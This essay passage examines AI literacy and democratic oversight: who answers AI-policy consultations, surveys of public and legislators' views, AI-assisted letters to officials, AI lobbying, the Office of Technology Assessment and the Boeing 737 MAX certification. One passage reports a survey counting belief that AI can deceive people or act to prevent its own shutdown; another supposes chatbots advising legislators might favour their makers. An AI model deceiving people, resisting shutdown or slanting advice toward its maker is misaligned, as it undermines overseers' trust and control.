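Pollsters seek out respondents, but in a public consultation the government publishes a question and waits for replies. It therefore hears only from people who know about the consultation, understand it and have time to respond. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) counted the respondents to three consultations on AI policy, held in Australia in 2023 and in Colombia and the US in 2024.

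Australia received 510 submissions, or roughly one for every 50,000 people. The US received 326, roughly one per million people, and Colombia 73, roughly one per 700,000. Academics sent 58% of Colombia's submissions and the private sector 25%, and only one was classed as coming from an individual. Individuals sent 36% of the 447 submissions Australia published, firms and trade associations together sent about 30%, and research bodies and think tanks sent 15%.

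Individuals sent 74% of the American replies, but Aaronson and Moreno judge that most were insiders with a stake in the issue. The issue was whether developers should publish their models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which others need to run it. The request for comment contained 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions, and people who had never heard of model weights would have had little reason to read it.

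People faced obstacles to taking part besides lack of knowledge, and these may have mattered more. Colombia's consultation was open for just over a week, and the ministry did not attach the draft policy to its announcement. One respondent complained that the draft was hard to find. Australia allowed two months and held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and 11 smaller meetings. Its consultation also coincided with the official report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal made more people willing to take part. If so, people responded because they had seen what an algorithm could do to someone like them, which did not require knowing how it worked.

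Aaronson and Moreno also did not test what the respondents knew about AI. Colombian academics probably know more about it than the average Colombian, but a consultation on fisheries might also attract mostly academics and companies. It would take an experiment to show that a lack of AI literacy itself keeps people away.

A skewed set of replies affects oversight only if officials act on it. Colombia published its final policy six days after the consultation closed, and Aaronson and Moreno found no changes they could trace to the replies. The Australian government explained how comments had influenced its plans, including the creation of a temporary group of expert advisers. It responded to submissions from the software company Salesforce, an insurance industry body and an anonymous individual, among others. Even so, Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments really changed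 its policy in response to the public.

Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that, on average across its member countries, only 32% of people think a government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation. People who doubt this have a good reason not to reply, however much they know about AI. Governments can avoid relying on volunteers by inviting citizens chosen by lot, as they do for mini-publics, but ordinary consultations remain much more common.

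### Whether the people who stay silent want different rules

Who replied matters less on questions where people agree, and most people agree on the broadest one, whether AI needs regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found in 2026 that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Average agreement that AI needs regulation was 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and above the midpoint in every country.

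People who knew more about AI supported regulating it slightly more. Lundgren and Tallberg asked three factual questions, which required people to recognise face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes as something people fear from AI. About 23% got all three right, and their support for regulation was about a quarter of a point higher than everyone else's, after adjusting for age, education, income, country and several attitudes. The differences between people with high and low education, and between people with high and low income, were each larger, at more than 0.6 points. But the test measures whether people follow news about AI more than whether they understand it, and it gives no credit for two correct answers.

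A legislator who knows that people support regulation still doesn't know what they want it to do. To find out, Lundgren and Tallberg showed each person nine pairs of imaginary proposals and asked which one in each pair they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This let the researchers measure how much each feature influenced people's choices. Aiming at safety instead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by about 12 percentage points, roughly four times the effect of either of the other features.

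Knowledgeable people favoured safety over innovation about as strongly as everybody else, but elites favoured it less. Lundgren and Tallberg defined elites as people with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, and compared them with people who had none of the three. The effect of aiming at safety was 8.5 points smaller among elites. Elites also leaned more towards government and away from technology firms, by a similar margin. If officials hear mainly from elites, they will therefore hear less about safety but more support for public authority. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned either comparison in advance, and they describe both as exploratory.

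Bryson Gillette found a larger difference by knowledge. People with high scores on its knowledge test were more cautious about advanced AI than people with low scores. Among high scorers, 79% thought the risk of human extinction was a good reason not to develop AI far more capable than people, compared with 48% of low scorers. High scorers preferred to leave decisions about such systems to scientific organisations, while low scorers most often chose the companies developing them.

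Self-rated knowledge showed the opposite pattern. Support for unrestricted development of AI was 52% among people who work in AI, 46% among people who considered themselves advanced or expert, and 39% among both daily users and people with the lowest test scores. A government that chose experts based on their own claims of expertise would get a very different group from one that tested them.

However, the link between knowledge and worry in Bryson Gillette's survey comes partly from how its test defines knowledge. The test counts it as knowledge to believe that AI can already deceive people or act to prevent its own shutdown, and people who believe these things will naturally worry more. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the survey. Low scorers were also less likely to see benefits: 68% of them thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop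 expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers. Some low scorers may have had few opinions about AI either way, like the people who answered "don't know" in the Eurobarometer.

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found across several studies that people with lower AI literacy were more willing to use AI, which seems to fit Bryson Gillette's result. Their explanation is that people who don't understand how AI works are more likely to find it magical and feel awe when it does something that seems to require human qualities. But people with lower AI literacy also tended to see AI as less capable and less ethical than more literate people did.

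People's willingness to use AI therefore doesn't reliably predict what they want from regulators. A person can enjoy a chatbot and still want the government to test it. Young American adults use chatbots the most and, according to Search Engine Journal, have deeper reservations about AI than older adults. People who know more about AI are sometimes more receptive to it. In the Dutch survey, they liked personalised content slightly more, with a correlation of 0.19.

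Elections may favour a different group than consultations do. The polling firm Verasight surveyed 2,840 registered voters and checked their voting records. Those who voted were more sceptical of AI than those who didn't, and more in favour of government regulation. A candidate who listened only to likely voters would hear more demand for regulation than there is among all registered voters.

On this evidence, the direction of the bias depends on why people take part. If they take part because they know about AI, officials will hear slightly more support for regulation than the public feels. If they take part because of their status or a job in the industry, officials will hear less concern for safety. The second bias seems more likely in consultations, since the replies that Aaronson and Moreno counted came largely from academics, firms and others with a professional interest.

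### How much unequal participation distorts

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a country has two groups of equal size, one more AI-literate than the other. If 60% of the more literate group and 75% of the less literate group want the government to put safety ahead of innovation, then 67.5% of the whole country wants this.

A pollster asks everyone, and 95% of the AI-literate but only 65% of the less literate give an opinion. The AI-literate make up 59% of those who answer, and 66% of the answers support safety. The government also holds a consultation, in which the AI-literate are ten times as likely to reply. They send 91% of the replies, and 61% of all replies support safety.

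The result depends on what each group wants, as two variations show:

| Literate who prefer safety | Less literate who prefer safety | Whole country | Poll | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 67.5% | 66% | 61% |
| 75% | 60% | 67.5% | 69% | 74% |
| 40% | 70% | 55% | 52% | 43% |

The government underestimates support for safety in the first case and overestimates it in the second, but it identifies the majority view correctly in both. When the groups are the same size, unequal participation can shift the result by at most half the difference between them, or 7.5 points in these two cases. The consultation reverses the majority only in the third case, where the groups are far apart and on opposite sides of 50%.

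"Don't know" answers probably distort real polls less than this one. If the two groups failed to answer at the rates that Binst and colleagues estimated for professionals and farmers, 1.6% and 6.9%, the poll in the first case would give 67.3%, almost exactly the right figure. People who refuse to take part in the survey are a bigger problem. Lundgren and Tallberg had so few respondents with little education in the UK, India and South Africa that they gave some of them about 16 or 17 times the weight of an average respondent. This weighting corrects the results only if those respondents have similar views to the people with little education who did not take part.

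The 15-point gap between the groups is also a guess. A gap that size is more plausible between groups that differ in status than between groups that differ in knowledge, because Lundgren and Tallberg found that people weigh safety against innovation in almost the same way however much they know.

Officials read consultation replies to learn things they did not know, as well as to see which side has more support. Suppose that fraud-detection software wrongly flags mothers who share a flat with relatives, and that most of these mothers are in the less literate group. Their silence might shift the result of a poll on safety and innovation by a fraction of a point, but a detailed letter from one of them to a consultation could reveal a fault that officials would otherwise miss and that the groups who do reply may not know about.

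### Letters that AI helps to write

People who are good at using AI can write to officials more often and in better prose, which could amplify their voices. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, ran the best-known test of whether officials would notice AI-written messages, which they described in *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023). They sent about 35,000 emails on six political issues to some 7,200 US state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, wrote the others.

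If legislators or their staff could recognise GPT-3's letters, they would probably have answered fewer of them. Kreps and Kriner found no statistically significant difference in reply rates on three of the issues. On the other three, GPT-3's letters got fewer replies, but only by about 2 percentage points on average. The experimenters sent the emails themselves, so the results don't show who would use such a tool in practice, and a reply doesn't mean that the letter influenced a vote. But GPT-3's writing was crude by the standards of 2026, and officials are unlikely to find letters from current models easier to spot.

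Since then, ordinary people have begun to write to public bodies with AI's help. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated from patterns of word use that, by late 2024, language models had written or heavily edited about 18% of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The share was slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates, at about 20% compared with 17% elsewhere. These figures are for areas, not individuals, so the people using AI there may have been the graduates. Still, they don't support the idea that only the well educated will benefit.

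The worked example shows why it matters who adopts the tools. Suppose AI lets each literate person who replies to the consultation send five letters instead of one, while the less literate still send one each. In the first case in the table, the share of letters supporting safety falls only from 61% to 60%, because the literate already sent nearly all of them. But an official who reads 50 letters at random can then expect only one from the less literate, down from four or five.

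Suppose instead that AI mostly helps people who found it hard to write to the government, so that the literate are only twice as likely to reply. The share of letters that support safety then rises to 65%, close to the true figure of 67.5%, and about 17 of the official's 50 letters come from the less literate.

In both cases, she learns less from the number of letters than she used to. Writing to a legislator once took an evening, so an official who received a thousand letters had reason to think that a thousand people cared enough to spend that time. Lupia and McCubbins describe this kind of effort as a reason to believe a speaker. When one person with a chatbot can produce a thousand different letters in a morning, an official needs another way to find out how many people are behind them, such as checking names and addresses or commissioning a poll.

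## What legislators know about AI and who informs them

In surveys from 2022 and 2023, about half of local elected officials in the US said they were not well enough informed to make decisions about AI. Legislators who lack knowledge of their own rely on staff, lobbyists, academics and, increasingly, chatbots. Experiments show that information from other people can change which bills legislators support. There is much less evidence that better-informed legislatures pass better AI laws.

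### Surveys of officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The survey received responses from 524 officials in 2022 and from a new sample of 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Across both years, 52% of respondents felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed.

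These are self-ratings, so the real gap in knowledge could be larger or smaller. Many of the officials had little reason to study AI, since 57% thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about it in the next few years.

Despite feeling uninformed, most officials supported regulation: 80% favoured stricter data privacy rules, and 72% favoured rules to make sure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, but support for specific policies did not change significantly. Officials may know what they want a law to achieve without knowing which rules would achieve it.

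Researchers know less about state legislators than about local officials, though state legislators write many more AI laws. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of just under 2%. Of those who answered, 96% supported careful management of AI, and 65% thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait. If legislators interested in AI were more likely to reply, the sample probably knew more about it than the average legislator.

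Republican legislators were about 31 percentage points less supportive than Democrats of building up the government's capacity and expertise in AI. The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the real gap could plausibly be anywhere between 10 and 50 points. Even a small gap would matter for remedies, because it means some legislators see public expertise as a step towards bigger government and may vote against funding it.

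Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* describes a more recent and even smaller poll. In March 2026, 40 of the 132 members of Ohio's legislature answered it anonymously. Most used AI in their work, but 38% were undecided about whether the government should use it more. Among Democrats, 73% wanted the federal government to regulate AI, compared with 28% of Republicans, who more often preferred the states. The percentages fit a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 8% of Republicans who wanted no regulation at all would be two people.

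### Whether legislators need to use AI to regulate it

More than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they rarely or never used AI in interviews for *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026). They included Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The reporters did not interview a random sample, so their count doesn't show how common this is. Five months earlier, *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (Bobic and Larreal, 2026) reported that over a dozen Democratic senators were experimenting with chatbots. One of them, Angus King, an 82-year-old independent who votes with the Democrats, used Claude during a hearing to look up figures on wind and solar power before questioning the energy secretary.

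Some politicians think anyone who regulates AI should use it. Senator Jim Banks told Otterbein and colleagues that experience with AI helps in legislating on it, and an anonymous House Democrat said that whoever oversees AI has to use it regularly. Senator Bernie Sanders, one of the industry's harshest critics, told Bobic and Larreal that people can't understand what they are talking about without getting a sense of the technology.

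Others disagree. Senator Tim Kaine said he had read a lot about AI and trusted his own judgement more than a chatbot's. Pallone compared AI to heroin, which legislators know they should regulate without having tried it.

Using AI shows legislators what current products can do. Someone whose only experience of AI was an early voice assistant would probably underestimate them. Using AI can also teach people when to doubt its answers. Senator Brian Schatz, who has used a chatbot to analyse funding requests, said it was wrong more often than people are. But Kaine had reached a similar conclusion without deliberately using AI, because a tool that summarises his emails kept getting them wrong.

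Any further benefits are doubtful. In the Searchlight and Tavern survey, regular users of chatbots were no better than other people at saying how a chatbot forms an answer. Using a chatbot also gives a senator no experience of software that ranks job applicants or flags benefit claims. FedScoop reported that Senate staff can use Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT, but according to *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026), Senate offices cannot use the more advanced tools that the AI safety debate is mostly about.

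Pallone's comparison works for deciding whether to regulate AI but is less useful for deciding how. Legislators who have never taken heroin can write good drug laws because doctors, chemists and the police tell them what they need to know. Most legislators will also depend on other people's knowledge of AI, whether or not they use a chatbot, so it matters a great deal who informs them.

### Lobbying as an information subsidy

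Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, proposed that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them. This differs from a common view of lobbying, in which companies use money or argument to change legislators' minds. A legislator has many goals and too little staff time to pursue them all. A lobbyist offers free research, draft text and political advice. This help, called an information subsidy, lets the legislator do more on the lobbyist's issue without using more of her own resources.

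Suppose two legislators, one who wants light regulation and one who wants strict regulation, each have 120 hours of staff time a month for AI policy. Drafting an amendment takes 40 hours, or 10 if a company's lobbyist supplies the research and a first draft. The company helps only the legislator who wants light regulation, so she can propose 12 amendments a month while her colleague can propose three. This help gives the company a lot of influence even though it hasn't changed anyone's mind.

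How useful this help is depends on how well an office understands AI. If the legislator who wants strict rules hires an aide who already understands AI, and each amendment then takes 20 hours, she can propose six. An office that knows little about AI gains more from a lobbyist's help than one that could do the work itself. Many campaigners for stricter rules offer the same kind of help, but companies usually have more money to spend on it.

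AI companies are spending much more on lobbying than they used to. According to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than in the same months of 2025. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology firm. In the first half of the year, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its own, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. The broadest total, from Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026),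 covers 11 companies and their trade associations.

These sums are large compared with what Congress might spend on its own technical advice. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) describes a Library of Congress request for an AI platform that would, among other things, help its researchers prepare briefings for members. Supporters of a new technology office for Congress last asked for $6 million.

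| Who | What for | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 technology companies and their trade associations | Federal lobbying | January to March 2026 | $20 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | Federal lobbying | July to September 2026 | $7.5 million |
| Meta | Federal lobbying | July to September 2026 | $5.9 million |
| Google | Federal lobbying | January to June 2026 | About $6.5 million |
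| Microsoft | Federal lobbying | January to June 2026 | About $5 million |
| Anthropic | Federal lobbying | January to June 2026 | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | Federal lobbying | January to June 2026 | $2.22 million |
| Congress | New technology office | Latest request | $6 million |
| Library of Congress | AI platform | 2026 request | $5.4 million |

The lobbying figures cover everything the companies lobby on, including taxes and government contracts, and don't show how much of the money paid for research or drafting. The companies also want different things, and a legislator can learn from their disagreements. The Project On Government Oversight notes that some of them favour more oversight.

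AI companies and investors had also given over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). This money could influence even a legislator who understands AI well, because she may fear that the groups will pay for advertisements against her.

Lobbyists have also been circulating draft AI bills in Congress. Kate Kohn, in the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), describes one that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Any legislator can see that a model expected to cause $900 million in damage would fall below the damage threshold. But a legislator without technical knowledge might debate the thresholds and overlook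 the harder questions of how a regulator could prove that a risk was foreseeable and imminent before anyone had used the model, and which of the company's test results it would need to see.

### How information changes what legislators do

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, ran a field experiment in a US state legislature to separate the effect of information from that of prior interest in a subject. A staff member of the legislature's Veterans Caucus briefed legislators one on one about randomly selected bills on veterans, using non-partisan technical research. The briefings raised cosponsorship (the number of legislators who formally put their names to a bill) by 60%. For example, if 10 in 100 legislators would have cosponsored a bill without a briefing, about 16 would have done so with one.

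Most of the briefings described bills favourably, but one criticised a bill because it contained a drafting flaw. Legislators who heard that briefing were less likely both to cosponsor the bill and to vote for it. So information can also discourage support, and it can change votes as well as public statements.

Zelizer studied research briefings that an adviser inside a legislature gave on bills unrelated to AI. The briefings had the largest effect when the adviser and the legislator were similar, which fits Lupia and McCubbins' finding that people believe experts whose interests they think they share. Legislators might discount the same research if it came from an AI company, or accept it too readily if they thought the company was on their side.

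For *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and others only described the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on links to further material and who signed up for or attended a webinar, but not how legislators voted. Compared with the emails that only described the think tank, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. The researchers concluded that the two worked equally well.

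A click doesn't show that anyone understood the material or changed a position. Still, the result suggests that an organisation doesn't need better evidence than its opponents to get a legislator's attention. This can help people harmed by AI, who may have a story but no statistics, and it can equally help a company with one impressive story about a patient whose life its product saved.

Offices in more professional legislatures, which tend to have more staff, longer sessions and higher pay, responded more to the emails. Opening an email and attending a webinar takes time, so free information may reach the legislatures that need it least. But offices in states with less experience of AI policy also responded more, which would help those states catch up.

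### Copied bills and chatbots in legislatures with few staff

Legislators without enough staff can save time by copying bills written by outside groups. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, studied bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which promotes pro-business laws in US states. He found that legislators were more likely to use these bills when they lacked the time and resources to write their own, especially if they already sympathised with business. The shortage of staff therefore helped business interests more than their opponents.

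*Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Jansa, Hansen and Gray, 2019) compared the texts of laws that had spread from state to state and found that legislatures with fewer resources copied more of the wording. Copying can be sensible, since a small legislature may do better to borrow another state's carefully written law than to write a poor one itself. However, it may also copy mistakes, or rules that suit the other state's courts and agencies but not its own. The study was not about AI, and the link between resources and copying might be different on a subject with few good laws to copy.

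Chatbots offer these legislators another way to save time. In South Dakota, where legislators have no full-time staff, state senator Amber Hulse uses AI for policy research, speeches and writing legislation, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). She might otherwise have asked a lobbyist or copied a model bill. If the chatbot gives her a balanced account of the arguments, she may depend less on lobbyists.

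Congress has far more staff, but they use chatbots too. One Republican aide told the Post that he writes amendments to spending bills with Copilot, and that his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and questions to ask them. House guidance forbids staff to finalise legislation with a chatbot, but most of the staff the newspaper interviewed didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case of either chamber punishing someone for breaking them. The public learned how Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office used AI only because an aide pasted part of a chatbot's reply, including its time stamp, into the summary of an amendment.

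Most of these chatbots come from companies that Congress is trying to regulate. The Washington Post did not report that any chatbot had favoured its maker, and a company caught arranging this would probably be harmed by the exposure. Shared omissions are a more likely problem. If many offices ask the same few models which witnesses to call, they may all overlook the same critic, who might have been the only person with a reason to expose a fault in the companies' evidence.

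### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to supply technical advice that did not come from interested parties. In the 1960s, committees that oversaw spending on science relied on experts from the executive agencies that would spend the money. Charles Mosher, a Republican representative, said Congress was "outmanned and outgunned". He and Emilio Daddario, a Democrat, spent years building support for the OTA, which Congress created in 1972.

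Congressional committees asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study particular subjects. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed the office. For its studies, OTA assembled panels of experts and interested groups who disagreed with one another. Its reports set out the options and their likely consequences but did not recommend one. This left elected politicians to choose between, for example, safety and cost, which answers part of the worry about technocracy. By the time it closed, OTA cost a little over $20 million a year and had produced about 750 reports and other publications.

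The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took years to earn the trust of both parties, as Erica Goldman explains in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). By 1977, its first director and the board's Republican vice chair had resigned, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Board members also had their own aides working inside it. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept OTA out of partisan fights. In 1984, OTA refused a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defence.

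The response to that paper also shows that good advice does not always determine what legislators do. Its author, the physicist Ashton Carter, concluded that a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles was too remote a prospect to guide national policy. Congress kept funding the missile defence programme for years, though usually with less money than President Reagan requested. Legislators could have accepted Carter's physics and still wanted the research for other reasons, such as putting pressure on the Soviet Union.

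### Why Congress closed it

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. One account, Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026), blames partisan politics and Newt Gingrich, the Republican who became Speaker of the House after his party won both chambers. The new majority had promised to cut Congress's own costs, and some Republicans thought OTA favoured Democrats.

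Goldman gives a different explanation, that too few members ever used the office. Members who had never used it had little reason to defend it. Both parties came to accept the office as fair, and its reports were credible but often did not address what members needed at the time. An OTA study could take more than a year, while a legislator might have to vote within weeks.

The two accounts are compatible, since a majority looking for something to cut would naturally choose an office with few defenders. But the partisan account doesn't explain everything. A Republican, Amo Houghton, led the attempt in the House to save OTA. Congress also never repealed the law that created OTA, so a later majority could have revived it by funding it. Democrats didn't do so when they controlled both chambers from 2007 to 2010, which suggests that weak demand outlasted Gingrich's majority. But demand may have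 been weak after 1995 because few members remembered having technical advice.

### Successors in Congress and offices in Europe

Other parts of Congress have taken on some of OTA's work. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes background reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, began experimenting with technology assessments in 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019. The team writes long assessments with policy options, as OTA did, and two-page briefings for members with little time. Unlike OTA, the team has no board of legislators from both parties, so fewer members have a personal stake in its work. Legislators writing AI laws also need to know what might happen next, while GAO usually checks what agencies have already done.

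Several European parliaments have kept their own offices. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology is best known for briefings of about four pages. In Germany, a research institute runs the parliament's technology assessment office under contract, which gives the office access to specialists but places them outside parliament. France addresses the problem of weak demand by having members of both chambers sit on the parliamentary technology office and lead its studies, so at least a few politicians have read each report. Such offices are not always secure. The Danish government stopped funding the Danish Board of Technology as a public body at the end of 2011, and the board continued as an independent foundation.

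In late October 2026, five members of the House introduced H.R. 10946, a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the lead sponsor is Mark Takano, a Democrat, and that the Republican Jay Obernolte is among the others. Congress had about two months left to pass the bill, and similar bills had failed before. At least two of the sponsors know AI well. Obernolte has a master's degree in it, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, went back to university in his seventies to study machine learning. Legislators who understand AI may be more aware of how much help Congress needs.

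The bill would address weak demand by requiring the office to answer questions within two weeks. This would make the office much more useful to a member preparing for a hearing, but answers written that quickly must rely mostly on existing research. If the office had to spend most of its time on such questions, it might never produce the long studies OTA was known for.

Some of its staff could be scientists and engineers on leave for up to a year from universities, research groups or industry. They would bring experience with recent AI systems that permanent officials might lack. But an engineer who expects to return to an AI company in a few months has a reason not to offend it. OTA's practice of seating people who disagree on the same panel would reduce this risk, as would keeping such engineers away from questions that affect their employers.

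The bill does not specify a funding amount. The latest funding request, $6 million, is about an eighth of OTA's final budget after adjusting for inflation, and an office of that size would have to choose its subjects carefully. Some experts have also doubted that Congress needs a separate office. In 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked for advice, recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead. That would avoid duplicated work, but it would leave the advice to organisations with many other duties.

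### Whether better-informed legislatures pass better AI laws

The most direct evidence that information improves lawmaking comes from the flawed bill in Zelizer's experiment. Legislators who learned about the flaw were less likely to support the bill, as competent overseers should be. But this was one bill, on veterans, and the briefing told legislators what the flaw was. No comparable experiment has shown that briefings lead legislators to remove loopholes from AI bills.

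The closest evidence for AI comes from case studies by Jacobson and colleagues. In 2021, Colorado's legislature debated a bill on how insurers use algorithms and data to set prices. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote and required insurers to test their own systems and report the results, though without enforcement.

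A year later, the same legislature considered limits on facial recognition. Six academics gave evidence on how well the technology works and whether it is biased, and all six supported the bill. Only two witnesses opposed it. This time some Republicans voted in favour, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill. The law paused purchases of the technology by police and public schools and set temporary rules for its use.

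The academics may have helped produce a tougher law with broader support. In the survey, legislators in each party ranked academics second among the people they would listen to on AI's ethical and social effects. But the bills also differed in other ways. The insurance bill focused on racial discrimination, on which the parties already disagreed, and faced an organised industry with much to lose. The legislators were largely the same people in both years, so a general rise in their AI literacy probably does not explain the different outcomes.

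Laws in two other states don't fit the idea that legislatures with more resources regulate AI more strictly. In 2019, Idaho's part-time legislature unanimously required public access to the documents behind the algorithms that courts use to decide whom to release before trial, with no exception for trade secrets. The same year, Illinois's much more professional legislature required employers only to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. The Illinois bill left its House committee without witnesses or debate.

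The American Bail Coalition, which represents an industry that such algorithms could put out of business, pressed Idaho's legislators for openness. Its motives were commercial, but it drew attention to a real problem that the algorithms' makers had no reason to raise. Legislators still weakened the bill before passing it, removing a requirement to show that the algorithms were free from bias. One opponent denied that the bias existed, and others doubted that anyone could test for it.

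Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that passed, so their cases can't show how often ignorance or knowledge stops a bill. A legislature that understood AI well might rightly reject a popular but badly written ban. Judging legislatures by how many laws, or how many strict laws, they pass would count this rejection as a failure. A better test would compare how often regulators can enforce laws once they take effect and how soon legislators have to correct them.

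Congress is another reason to doubt that knowledge is the main obstacle. Its members have far more staff than most state legislators and can call almost any expert they like. Yet in 2023, when states enacted 14 AI laws, Congress passed no comprehensive one, which Hatz and colleagues attribute to a lack of consensus. Better advice won't necessarily produce agreement. In Zelizer's experiment, briefings persuaded legislators who were already inclined to support a bill but not those who were unlikely to, which widened the gap in support between the two groups.

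## Expertise gaps in the oversight of aircraft, banks and medicines

Regulators have decades of experience overseeing companies that know more than they do. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's staff do most of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed. Bank supervisors let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, and German banks understated it. US drug reviewers, by contrast, reanalyse companies' trial data themselves. A lack of expertise only partly explains the failures with the aircraft and the banks, and the drug reviewers' expertise has not always decided the outcome.

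### How Boeing's staff came to certify the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new American aircraft before anyone can sell or fly it in the US. The agency has too few staff to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has delegated some of the work to manufacturers' employees. Under a scheme the agency created in 2005, these employees, called authorised representatives, check their own company's designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA meant to delegate routine work and keep anything new or critical to safety for itself.

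*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 all 91, according to The Columbian. Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 staff, while about 1,500 Boeing employees worked on the FAA's behalf.

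Delegation on this scale was normal. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, so delegation does not by itself make flying dangerous. But delegation works only if someone correctly identifies which parts of a design are new, and the FAA relied on Boeing to do this.

### What FAA staff knew about the flight-control software

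Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise too far in some conditions. To correct this, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

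In 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS to regulators. They worried that calling it a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact", and planned to present it as an addition to an existing system. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines, which had ordered 200 aircraft, a discount of at least $1 million on each one if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator.

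In 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. Some FAA staff knew about this and others did not:

| What Boeing knew | What FAA staff knew |
|---|---|
| MCAS existed | Boeing told them early on, but briefly and as a change to an existing system |
| MCAS was now more powerful and worked at lower speeds | FAA test pilots knew, but the engineer who reviewed its safety assessment did not, nor did the official who let Boeing remove it from the pilots' manual |
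| In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took over 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic" | The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told them, though at least four authorised representatives knew |
| A sensor failure could be catastrophic, though Boeing thought it extremely unlikely | Boeing treated this analysis as an internal document and did not submit it |

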